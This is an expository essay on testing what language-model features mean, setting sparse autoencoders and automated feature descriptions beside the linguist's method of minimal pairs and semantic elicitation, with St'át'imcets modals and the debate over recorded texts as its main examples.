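# Testing what a model feature means with minimal pairs, a method from field linguistics

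## What a feature is and how its meaning is read from examples

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model as well as its output. Researchers in the field routinely try to work out what a *feature* of a language model means. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and inactive on others, and researchers want to know which property of the text makes the difference. They usually collect the passages on which the feature responds most strongly and look for what they share. Linguists describing a little-known language have a comparable problem with its words and constructions. One of their standard tools is the *minimal pair*, two items that differ in only one respect, which a native speaker then judges. Some interpretability researchers now test features in the same way, with the model in place of the speaker.

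### Activations and mixed neurons

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An *activation* is a number that measures how strongly one unit responds at one token. The simplest unit to examine is a single neuron, which is one position in the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the ideal case, a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. A researcher who found such a neuron could label it without further study.

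Few neurons in language models respond to only one kind of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in very small networks, including one with five features to represent in two dimensions. The overlap does little harm when each feature is rare, because two rare features seldom occur together.

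Bricken and colleagues show that mixed neurons can arise even without superposition. In their example, a model receives four equally likely kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token, and has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

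### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's vectors in terms of directions that are, with luck, less mixed than neurons. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, an SAE takes a vector *x* with *n* entries and computes

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

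$$\hat{x} = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

The first line is the encoder. It gives the activation of feature *i*, for each *i* from 1 to *m*, with *m* much larger than *n*. Training sets the vector *e*<sub>i</sub> and the number *b*<sub>i</sub>, and the function ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the original vector as a constant vector *c* plus a weighted sum of *m* directions, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>m</sub>. Each direction is one feature. Training minimises

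$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activation and so drives most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and mostly studied a set of 4,096 features. He and colleagues use a newer variant, JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their sum. For the smallest of their three Qwen3 models they trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active ones per token.

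This loss has no term for meaning, so the features come out as numbered directions, and somebody has to find out what each one tracks. In a few cases a researcher can do this almost exactly. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined seemed to track Arabic script, which a simple program can recognise because it occupies its own blocks of characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. The feature did less well on *sensitivity*, meaning how reliably it activates when the property is present. It missed the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active instead. The team chose such cases because they were easy to check. Most features track things that no simple program can recognise, such as text about fantasy games (the team's own example).

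### The one-pass pipeline

Researchers interpret those features by reading examples, and since 2023 language models have done most of the reading. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the older model GPT-2. OpenAI released a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

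Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and note the strength of each activation. A second language model, the explainer, is given the marked passages and asked to state concisely what they have in common. Its answer is a *one-pass description* because the explainer looks at the examples once and never tests its idea on new text. Describing a million features costs about $200, which is cheap enough to cover a whole SAE.

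A further language model then scores the description. Three scores are in common use.

- **Simulation.** The scorer sees only the description and a passage, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
- **Detection.** The scorer sees the description and several whole passages, and decides which of them activate the feature.
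- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

In a July 2024 account of the method, the research group EleutherAI builds the detection test from five passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, plus twenty random passages on which the feature is inactive. For fuzzing, it takes seven activating passages from each tenth, marks the tokens that activate the feature in five of them, and marks inactive tokens in the other two. The two tests reveal different mistakes. For example, a description that names the right word but omits the context in which it must appear can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate descriptions of 81 features, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and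 detection (0.59).

GPT-4's descriptions of features vary in quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists its descriptions of the first five features of one SAE. The features are in arbitrary order, so these five were not selected for their results. A description about the letter W and words that begin with it had a simulation score of 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit nearly any sentence, scored −0.11.

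The models that write the descriptions have improved greatly since then, but the procedure is much the same. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) has Gemini 3 Flash write one description per feature from 32-token windows, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a description of 10 to 20 tokens, followed by a simulation score, as typical. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains dedicated explainer models and compares them with Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions that relies on the method of Bills and colleagues and that the paper treats as the state of the art. Some entries on Neuronpedia fail to identify a pattern. For one neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the site shows a GPT-4 Turbo description to the effect that no specific pattern activates it, with no score.

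### What a set of examples leaves open

If the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly all come from court rulings, they share a topic, but they also share words such as "plaintiff", a formal register, long sentences and citations of numbered sections. The feature may track any one of these properties or some combination. The explainer has to pick, and will tend to pick the topic because a summary of ten court rulings would mention it. Ten more rulings would not help, because properties that occur together in ordinary text would occur together in the new examples too.

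The passages also don't show what the feature does later in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

The choice of passages also affects the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the top-activating examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while descriptions written from the whole range of activation were sometimes too broad to be informative. A researcher who also scores descriptions only on the top examples will miss the failures on weaker activations.

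Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how far reading a feature's meaning from examples can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They then picked neurons at random from the final layer and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, different collections suggested different meanings, each convincing on its own. On the Quora data, it looked like a detector of questions about songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" On one of the Wikipedia sets, it picked out historical events, or perhaps sentences that open with a date. In the novels, it picked out people taking things from pockets and briefcases.

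Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, without knowing whether they were reading top-activating or random sentences. As a control, they also read the top sentences for random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly drawn sentences. So a clear pattern among the top examples is very weak evidence that the unit encodes that pattern.

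Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences farthest along any direction differ between collections. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the top-ranked ones resemble each other. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that are not there. BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but they are rare. The team checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23 to 30% of word and neuron pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four.

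That study concerned neurons and whole-sentence vectors, and SAEs are designed to supply cleaner units, so its result may not fully apply to SAE features. But their scores show a related instability. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same SAE features in two models while varying the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. The paper reports how much of the variation in scores is due to stable differences between features, and treats a share under 0.5 as poor. Across corpora, the share for detection was 0.15 in one model and 0.41 in the other, and for simulation it was 0.03 and 0.16. Detection was still the steadiest score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, staying under 0.3 even when only the wording changed. Some of the shift between corpora may reflect real differences, since a feature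 can be specific to one kind of text. But the scores also disagreed between two corpora of general web text, where that explanation is less plausible.

A steadier score would still not separate rival descriptions. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. If we score the broad description by detection, with random passages as the inactive items, hardly any of those passages will contain "stop", so the scorer will sort nearly everything correctly and the wrong description will pass. The test needs "stop" in another setting, such as "the bus stop", to expose the error. A *near miss* is an input of this kind, which resembles the activating ones but lacks the property in the description.

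### Minimal pairs

Linguists face the same difficulty and address it with minimal pairs. English speakers hear *pat* and *bat* as different words, and only the first consonant differs, so the difference between *p* and *b* must be what distinguishes them. Recordings of *pat* alone could not show this, however many there were, because every recording would have all the word's properties.

The method also works for grammar. "The key is missing" and "the keys are missing" fit at least two rules: the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject, or it agrees with the nearest noun before it. More sentences like these would also fit both rules. But the rules make opposite predictions about the pair "the key to the cabinets is missing" and "the key to the cabinets are missing". Speakers accept the first sentence and reject the second, which eliminates the nearest-noun rule.

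In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) apply much the same standard to features. They treat a description as a hypothesis, and they consider the evidence weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. Correct predictions on unseen texts, including texts where the feature is inactive, are stronger evidence, and tests with near misses and counterexamples are stronger still. They add that a test must hold constant whatever the hypothesis holds constant. For example, a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track that contrast when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word may stop responding.

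For neuron 221, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the reading on several datasets. That exposes a bad description but doesn't identify the property the neuron responds to. A minimal pair would test for that property directly. One could change "song" to "painting" in the Clapton question, or keep "song" and remove the quotation marks around the title, and compare the activations before and after each change. A large drop after one change and none after the other would show whether the neuron depends on the word or the quotation marks, at least in sentences of that form.

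## How a field linguist tests the meaning of one word

Most linguists who study meaning in the field now follow a procedure that Lisa Matthewson of the University of British Columbia set out in *On the methodology of semantic fieldwork* (2004). In this kind of questioning, called *elicitation*, the linguist asks a speaker, known as the *consultant*, to translate whole sentences and to judge sentences that the linguist has built, then infers the word's meaning from the answers. Linguists rarely ask the consultant what a word means.

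### Translations and judgments

Translation usually comes first, because it gives the linguist a sentence that the consultant accepts. In *Elicitation*, a handout for a field methods course, Erlewine (2016) tells students to ask for translations of well-formed English sentences or single content words, and to avoid function words such as "all", "the" and "every". A consultant can translate "dog" on its own, but with "must" has to guess whether the linguist is thinking of "she must be home by now" or "she must be home by ten". Some languages use different words for the two meanings.

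Whole sentences can be ambiguous too. "Mary washed her car" may be about Mary's own car or the car of a sick friend she is helping with chores. Erlewine's remedy is to describe one of these situations in full before asking for the translation.

Even a good translation is a poor guide to how many meanings a word has. In *A unified modal semantics for 'out-of-control' marking in St'at'imcets*, Davis, Matthewson and Rullmann (2007) studied *ka-…-a*, a marker that wraps around the verb in St'at'imcets (also known as Lillooet), a Salish language of western North America. They argue that the marker has one meaning with two readings, ability and involuntary action, although its English translations look unrelated: "be able to", "manage to", "suddenly", "accidentally" and "non-controllable". Matthewson (2004) treats a translation as a clue and holds that only judgments of truth in particular contexts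 can establish what makes a sentence true.

Consultants give three kinds of judgment. In a *grammaticality* judgment, the consultant decides whether a sentence is well formed, and linguists put an asterisk before rejected sentences. In a *truth-value* judgment, the linguist describes a situation and the consultant decides whether the sentence is true in it. In a *felicity* judgment, the consultant decides whether the sentence would be fitting to say in that situation, and linguists mark a poor fit with #.

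A pair of English examples in *Focused investigation of modality in African languages* shows why the last two need separate questions. In the first context, Nolan's mother has said that he can go swimming with his friends if he wants to. "Nolan may go swimming" fits, and "Nolan must go swimming" doesn't. In the second, a teacher has taken the whole class to the pool and everyone has to swim, so "must" fits and "may" doesn't. Both unacceptable sentences carry the same mark, but they are unacceptable for different reasons. "Must" is false in the first context, since nobody is making Nolan swim. "May" is arguably true in the second, since he is allowed to do what he has to do, but it is too weak for a speaker who could have said "must". If a linguist asks only "would you say that here?", the speaker will answer "no" both times, and the linguist won't learn whether the sentence is false or just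 too weak.

Comparing such answers across languages requires two assumptions, which the linguist Amy Rose Deal stated in 2015. The first is that a sentence and its translation mean the same thing. The second is that speakers of different languages accept sentences expressing the same range of propositions in a given context. Erlewine teaches both as starting hypotheses and warns that they sometimes fail.

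Consultants often have their own theories about their grammar. Erlewine advises linguists to listen, take notes, thank the consultant, and treat the theory as one more clue. People can speak a language without explicitly knowing its rules. An English speaker may well explain that "must" expresses obligation and a minute later say "I must have left my keys in the car", where nobody is obliged to do anything. The explanation suggests something to test, but the evidence is how the speaker uses the word. For the same reason, Erlewine discourages questions that ask the consultant for an analysis, such as "Is that a past tense verb?" Erlewine also advises against asking "Can you think of a situation where this might be true?", because inventing situations is the linguist's job.

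### The case of *k'a*

One of the best-known results of this procedure concerns *k'a*, a small St'át'imcets word that attaches to the first word of its clause. It is a *modal*, the class of words that includes "must", "may" and "should". Rullmann, Matthewson and Davis published their analysis of it in 2008, and Matthewson (2010), in *Cross-linguistic variation in modality systems*, restates it with this example:

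*wá7=k'a s-t'al l=ti=tsítcw-s=a s=Philomena*

A linguist who first hears the sentence translated as "Philomena must be in her house" will naturally guess that *k'a* means "must". The guess has two parts. The first is about the word's strength, which linguists call *force*. "Must" presents something as necessary, and "might" presents it as only possible. There are degrees in between, such as weak necessity, which Matthewson (2024) illustrates with "Zoe should meet with her thesis supervisor". The second part is about the grounds for the statement, often called its *flavour*. "Philomena must be in her house" can be a conclusion from evidence (an *epistemic* use) or a report of what some rule requires (a *deontic* use), because English "must" allows both.

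To test the guess, the linguist keeps the sentence and changes the situation. For example:

- Philomena said she would stay in all day, her car is outside, and the lights have just come on.
- Philomena isn't at work, and she could equally well be at home, at the shop or at her sister's.
- Nobody knows where Philomena is, but her doctor has ordered her to stay at home.

Each hypothesis about *k'a* predicts its own pattern of answers.

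| Hypothesis | Evidence nearly settles it | Evidence leaves it open | A rule requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k'a* means "must" | accept | reject | accept |
| *k'a* means "might" | true, perhaps too weak | accept | reject |
| *k'a* marks a conclusion from evidence, of any strength | accept | accept | reject |

In Matthewson's account, the sentence can mean that Philomena must be in her house or that she might be, depending on the context, but it is never about a rule. The bottom row shows this pattern. The "must" hypothesis is wrong about force, because *k'a* can also mean "might", and about flavour, because *k'a* can't express a rule.

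The answers also show where the wrong guess came from. If the linguist supplies no context, the consultant will imagine one. A consultant who pictures a lit window will translate the sentence with "must", and one who pictures an ordinary afternoon may choose "might". The linguist would then mistake a fact about the imagined situation for a fact about the word. The context is therefore as much a part of the stimulus as the words are. A minimal pair in this work is usually one sentence in two contexts, or two sentences in one context.

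Another modal, *ka* (a separate item from *ka-…-a*), has the opposite flavour. Matthewson translates one sentence containing *ka* as "You must / can / may see your husband now", and the sentence can only be about what somebody requires or permits. A St'át'imcets modal therefore fixes the flavour and leaves the force to the context, whereas English modals typically do the reverse.

### What analysis followed

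Rullmann, Matthewson and Davis could have said that *k'a* is ambiguous, with one entry in the dictionary for "must" and another for "might". They proposed a single meaning instead. It uses the standard idea that modals are about possible worlds, meaning ways that things could be. Let *B* be the set of best worlds, those that agree with the relevant facts and come closest to some standard, such as what the rules demand or what normally happens. For a claim *p*:

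$$\text{must } p: \quad p \text{ is true in every world in } B$$

$$\text{might } p: \quad p \text{ is true in at least one world in } B$$

$$\textit{k'a } p: \quad p \text{ is true in every world in } f(B), \text{ where } f(B) \subseteq B$$

The function *f* picks some or all of the best worlds, depending on the context. Suppose *B* has four worlds, and Philomena is at home in three and at her sister's in the fourth. Then "must" is false and "might" is true. The sentence with *k'a* is false if *f* picks all four worlds, and true if it picks only worlds in which she is at home. The more worlds *f* picks, the stronger the claim, and when it picks all of them, *k'a* is as strong as "must". A separate condition restricts *k'a* to conclusions from evidence, which accounts for its fixed flavour.

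The semanticists Angelika Kratzer, Paul Portner and Tyler Peterson later independently suggested that a second ranking of the worlds could replace the function *f*. Matthewson calls this a very sensible suggestion and adopts it in part of the 2010 paper. The change affects how the theory narrows down the best worlds, but not the facts about which sentences speakers accept.

The "might" hypothesis is harder to rule out than the table suggests. Anything that must be true is also possible, so a sentence with a word that means "might" would be true in both evidence contexts. English speakers find "might" too weak when the evidence is strong because they could say "must" instead. But Rullmann and colleagues argue that St'át'imcets has no modal that can only mean "must", so its speakers would have no stronger word to prefer. They might accept a plain possibility word in both contexts, and the linguist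 would mistake it for a word of variable force.

*Focused investigation of modality in African languages* lists Gitksan, Nez Perce and Washo, alongside St'át'imcets, as languages whose modals vary in force between possibility and necessity. In Nez Perce, though, one suffix appears to vary in sentences where a possibility word would be true anyway.

Negation can separate the two hypotheses because it reverses the order of strength. "It is not the case that Nolan may swim" forbids him to swim, while "It is not the case that Nolan must swim" only leaves him free not to. If a word expresses only possibility, negating it should always produce the stronger, forbidding reading. If it can also express necessity, negating it should sometimes allow the weaker one. The contexts that refuted "must" don't distinguish the hypotheses, so a linguist has to build new sentences.

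Flavour raises a similar question, because "conclusion from evidence" covers many sorts of evidence. Matthewson, Rullmann and Davis argued in 2007 that *k'a* requires the speaker to have made an inference. A suitable pair would hold the speaker's confidence constant and change only its source. In one context the speaker sees the lights on in Philomena's house, and in the other a reliable neighbour tells the speaker that she is in. If the 2007 analysis is right, *k'a* should fit only the first context.

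### What rejected sentences add

Translations and recordings contain only sentences that speakers say, so they give no direct evidence of what speakers would refuse to say, and many hypotheses differ only on that. Erlewine calls speakers' judgments a valuable source of *negative data*, meaning evidence that a sentence is impossible, false or out of place.

The St'át'imcets subjunctive, the main subject of Matthewson's 2010 paper, shows how much one rejection can do. It is a set of verb endings, and adding one changes a sentence as follows:

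- *gúy't=ka ti=sk'úk'wm'it=a* ("The child should sleep.")
- *gúy't=ás=ka ti=sk'úk'wm'it=a* ("I hope the child sleeps.")

The two sentences differ only in the ending *=as*, and an obvious first guess is that *=as* means "I hope". If so, it should also work without *ka*. But speakers reject the version without it:

- \**gúy't=as ti=sk'úk'wm'it=a* (intended: "I hope the child sleeps.")

The accepted and rejected sentences form a minimal pair in syntax. They have the same intended meaning and differ only in that the second lacks *ka*, so that must be why the second is unacceptable. In this sentence, the ending can't express a hope by itself and depends on a modal that is already there.

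Matthewson argues from the meaning of the accepted sentence that the ending *=as* is not a second modal that the language requires alongside *ka*. If *=as* and *ka* each contributed a "should", the sentence would mean something like "it should be the case that the child should sleep", and it doesn't mean that.

A rejection is useful only if the linguist knows the reason for it. Erlewine's handout lists several reasons unrelated to grammar. The consultant may be unable to think of a context for the sentence, or may object to the pronunciation. The sentence may also be culturally inappropriate or just false at the moment. Acceptance can mislead as well. Some consultants mishear a sentence and approve a slightly different one, which is why Erlewine recommends asking them to repeat it. Others say yes to be helpful, and they answer "Would you ever say…?" more reliably than "Can I say…?"

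The other safeguard is to repeat the test with different words. If speakers rejected *=as* only with "sleep", the verb might be the problem. Matthewson's paper reports that speakers also rejected "It's raining today" and "It is a good day" when the ending was added to turn them into wishes. They accepted an instruction to pretend to be an owl, and fly around and hoot, when it had both the ending and *ka*, but rejected it when only *ka* was removed.

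Speakers do accept the ending without a modal in a few set wishes, such as one for a good birthday, and in sentences built like "It is Lémya7 who is first", which becomes "May Lémya7 be first". Matthewson describes these uses as very restricted and partly conventional, and doesn't fully explain why they are possible. The Lémya7 pair isn't strictly minimal, because the article before "first" changes along with the ending. Matthewson sets this second difference aside because other rules of the language predict it. Linguists often can't avoid an extra change like this, and they have to argue that it doesn't affect the test.

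Speakers also disagree. The owl sentence with *ka* comes from the Upper St'át'imcets dialect. Speakers of the Lower dialect correct it to a version that has the subjunctive ending but no *ka*, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that the ending needs a modal. Matthewson cites an argument that the corrected version is a hidden "it is…who" construction, one of the known exceptions. Averaging the answers from both dialects would have obscured this difference. Pasquereau's report on personal methods of fieldwork treats variation in judgments as a regular part of the work, along with making stimuli and keeping track of the data.

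### Choosing the next pair

Erlewine describes elicitation as a loop. The linguist gets a translation, changes the sentence as little as possible, asks for a judgment, and then either changes the sentence again or returns to translation. The linguist chooses each change based on which hypotheses they have not yet ruled out. A pair of sentences is worth asking about if at least two of those hypotheses predict different judgments, and other pairs can wait, however natural the sentences are.

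Matthewson's argument about the subjunctive can be read this way, although the paper doesn't present its data in the order of the interviews. Once we know the ending needs a modal, we can ask what it does to that modal. Matthewson borrows Portner's framework, in which grammatical moods restrict a modal's flavour. In English, for instance, the "may" of "May you be happy" requires the sentence to be about somebody's wishes. If the St'át'imcets ending worked like that, it would sound natural only in wishes.

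The next pairs to try, then, have nothing to do with wishes. In a command, adding the ending turns "You'd better go to Vancouver" into the gentler "You could go to Vancouver". In a question, it turns "What happened to me?" into "I don't know what happened to me". Both versions of the question contain *k'a*, and only the ending differs. In another of Matthewson's examples, "Has she already got my letter?" becomes "I wonder if she's already got my letter", but the second version adds both *k'a* and the ending, so that pair alone couldn't show which one changed the meaning.

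The ending therefore appears with requests and uncertainty as well as wishes, so the hypothesis of a fixed flavour fails. Across the accepted sentences, the ending turns a demand into a hope, a command into a suggestion, and a question into a remark that the listener needn't answer. Matthewson's revised hypothesis is that the ending weakens the modal. In terms of the worlds above, it requires that *p* be false in at least one of the best worlds. If the function *f* picked all of the best worlds, the sentence would contradict itself, so the reading as strong as "must" disappears.

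Matthewson applies this to the sentence about the sleeping child. Suppose the best worlds are those in which the speaker gets an early night. Without the ending, the sentence can mean that the child sleeps in all of those worlds, so nothing else would satisfy the speaker. With the ending, the child must be awake in at least one of them, perhaps because the speaker's spouse is looking after the child. The sentence then makes a claim only about some of the best worlds, such as those in which the spouse gets an early night too. The speaker would be glad if the child slept but could be satisfied in another way, which is roughly what "I hope" conveys.

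This explanation works only because *ka* has no fixed force. An ending that rules out the strongest reading needs a modal that also has weaker ones, and earlier studies had found that *ka* and *k'a* both do. Those findings support the analysis of the subjunctive, but any mistake in them would carry over to it. Matthewson's analysis covers seven of the nine uses of the subjunctive listed in the paper. The other two involve a particle, *t'u7*, and Matthewson leaves them for later work.

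Sometimes the usual test isn't possible in a language. Matthewson wanted to know whether the weakening is part of what a speaker asserts or a condition the speaker takes for granted. Linguists usually test this by putting the sentence under "not" or "if", which affect what is asserted but not what is taken for granted. But when the subjunctive occurs with negation in St'át'imcets, the ending attaches to the negative word itself and probably isn't affected by it. In "if" clauses the ending is obligatory, so there is no version without it to compare. Matthewson therefore turned to questions. "I wonder if Lémya7 is the chief" has the ending, and the sentence can't be understood as asking whether the weakening condition holds. This favours the view that the condition is taken for granted, though the evidence comes from the only construction that allows the comparison.

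### Getting the contrast from a story

The consultant knows that the linguist is asking about a sentence, and this weakens the judgments even when the contexts are better. Majid (2012) asks whether a speaker accepts a sentence because the meaning allows it, or because of the context and repeated questioning. Some linguists go further and distrust constructed sentences on principle. Majid suggests using stimuli that contain no language, such as pictures.

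Pictures can play a small part in ordinary elicitation. Nederveen and Oliver (2024) studied modals in Secwepemctsín, another Salish language, and occasionally used them to help consultants keep track of a context. One example is *xwent*. Speakers use it for physical ability, for permission and for what circumstances allow, so a linguist who sees it in a sentence such as "He or she can lift it" might think it is only about ability. To find the other uses, the linguist has to describe situations that differ in fairly subtle ways, and a listener can easily lose track of the details.

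A *targeted construction storyboard* uses pictures instead of asking the consultant for a judgment. Strang Burton and Lisa Matthewson describe the technique in a chapter of *Methodologies in Semantic Fieldwork* (2015), edited by Bochnak and Matthewson. The linguist draws a short story whose plot calls for a particular meaning at a particular point. The consultant learns the story, then tells it in their own language and their own words, using the pictures as a guide. The linguist doesn't propose any sentences, and the consultant can concentrate on the story.

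A storyboard for *k'a* might follow two friends who are looking for Philomena. In an early picture they have no idea where she is, and one of them thinks she might be at home. Later they find her car outside her house and the lights on, and the same friend concludes that she must be there. If the consultant uses *k'a* at both points, the linguist sees it used with both weak and strong evidence without having asked about the contrast. The linguist still controls the context by choosing what the characters know in each picture.

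The method produces more natural speech but gives the linguist less control. The consultant may tell the story without any modal, or may change several words between the two scenes, so the sentences no longer form a minimal pair. If a word never turns up, it may be impossible in that scene, or the consultant may just have preferred another wording. To find out which, the linguist can put the missing word into a sentence from the recording and ask the consultant to judge the result.

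## The dispute over recorded texts and direct questioning

Some linguists reject most of the procedure just described. They hold that a grammar should rest on recorded stories and conversations, which field linguists call *texts*, and that sentences built by a linguist are poor evidence. Alexandra Aikhenvald made this case in her introduction to the *Oxford Handbook of Evidentiality* (2018), and Matthewson replied in 2022.

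### The case for recorded speech

Much of the objection is explained by *evidentials*, the grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something, which Aikhenvald studies. In the *Oxford Handbook of Evidentiality*, she gives the example of Tariana, a language of Brazil with five evidentials. A speaker who saw José playing football adds *-naka* to the verb. One who only heard the game adds *-mahka*, and one who infers that he played because his boots and the ball are gone adds *-nihka*. The other two mark what the speaker heard from someone else and what the speaker assumes from general knowledge. A sentence with no evidential is ungrammatical, and people judge a speaker who uses the wrong one to be incompetent.

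When a linguist asks for a Tariana translation of "José is playing football", the consultant has to imagine a source for the information because the English sentence doesn't give one. The linguist may never notice. A linguist who does notice the marker may interpret it by analogy with English. "They say José is playing" often suggests doubt in English, but the Tariana marker for reports doesn't. Aikhenvald thinks that linguists who start from ideas of what a language should have tend to make this kind of mistake, and that elicitation tends to give "unnatural, artificial results". There is a similar worry about constructed inputs for language models.

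Aikhenvald's alternative is immersion, in which the linguist joins the community, learns the language, works through recorded texts and listens to how people of all ages speak. The passage describing this is quoted in *More on fieldwork* (2007), a blog post from PARADISEC, an archive of endangered-language recordings. This approach has some support. González Pérez (2024), in *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language*, reports from rural China that even a basic to intermediate command of the language complements elicitation and sometimes outperforms it. *Context and consciousness*, an article on documenting evidentials, warns that direct questions can miss markers that speakers use unconsciously.

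### The case for asking

Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork* (2022), replies that Aikhenvald confuses a starting hypothesis with a conclusion. A linguist may start by guessing that *k'a* means "must", but the guess has to be tested, and in that case it failed. Matthewson adds that linguists doing this kind of fieldwork have repeatedly found subtle differences between languages.

The main argument against relying only on texts is that a construction missing from them may still be possible in the language. One of Aikhenvald's own questions for fieldworkers, for example, is whether a noun phrase can carry an evidential. A single example in a text would show that it can, but if there were none, a linguist could not conclude that it can't, however many texts there were. A linguist who elicits can put an evidential on a noun phrase, supply a suitable context and ask a speaker whether it is acceptable.

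Some arithmetic shows the scale of the problem. If a construction occurs on average once in 10,000 clauses, and occurrences are independent, the chance that a collection of *N* clauses contains none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^N$$

This falls below 5% only when *N* reaches about 30,000. The linguist would have to record, transcribe and translate all those clauses without knowing beforehand how rare the construction is.

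Texts also seldom supply the context needed to decide between two hypotheses. To learn the strength of *k'a* from a story, a linguist would need both a scene in which the evidence leaves the question open and knowledge of what evidence the speaker had. Matthewson compares waiting for such a sentence to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall.

Matthewson also asks readers to judge English sentences, such as "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later". Most English speakers, including two of Matthewson's acquaintances, can tell that something is odd, and there is no obvious reason why speakers of other languages couldn't do the same. A reviewer noted that the comparison isn't exact, because field consultants often get their instructions in a second language. Matthewson accepts that this can cause difficulties but thinks linguists can reduce them.

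### What the two sides actually disagree about

Part of the dispute is about terms. Aikhenvald quotes the linguist R. M. W. Dixon as saying that grammatical elicitation "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork". But Dixon had earlier defined it narrowly, as going through a set of sentences in a shared language such as English and asking for translations. In *Field linguistics* (2007), Dixon allows elicitation at a late stage if the linguist conducts it in the language under study. Aikhenvald's position has hardened. In *Checklist of points* (2004), Aikhenvald asked for examples from texts or conversations and "not just from elicitation", but in the 2018 introduction tells fieldworkers to avoid elicitation.

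The term "natural" is no better defined. Balykova (2026), in *"Natural" and "elicited" language data*, reviews the main fieldwork manuals and finds that few define either term and some contradict their own definitions. In one of Balykova's examples, two researchers recorded a traditional Andean story about a flooded city. One heard it in a conversation about travel plans, and the other elicited it formally. The elicited version had less detail, less reported speech and fewer links to the occasion. Both are texts, but a linguist studying reported speech could get a different impression from each.

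Balykova would drop both terms and have linguists state how they obtained each item. The categories run from speech that would have happened anyway to sentences whose form the linguist specified. The first kind no longer exists for some languages, such as Guató, which Balykova works on. Two elderly speakers in Brazil remember it but haven't used it in daily life for years.

Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Linguists can check whether speakers' judgments match what the same speakers say unprompted, and whether elicitation makes languages look more like English. On the second point, *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere* (Bohnemeyer, 2011) lists errors such as mistaking an evidential for a perfect tense like "has gone". Bohnemeyer blames rough English translations based on whatever examples the linguist happened to find. Somebody who worked only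 from translated texts could easily make the same mistake.

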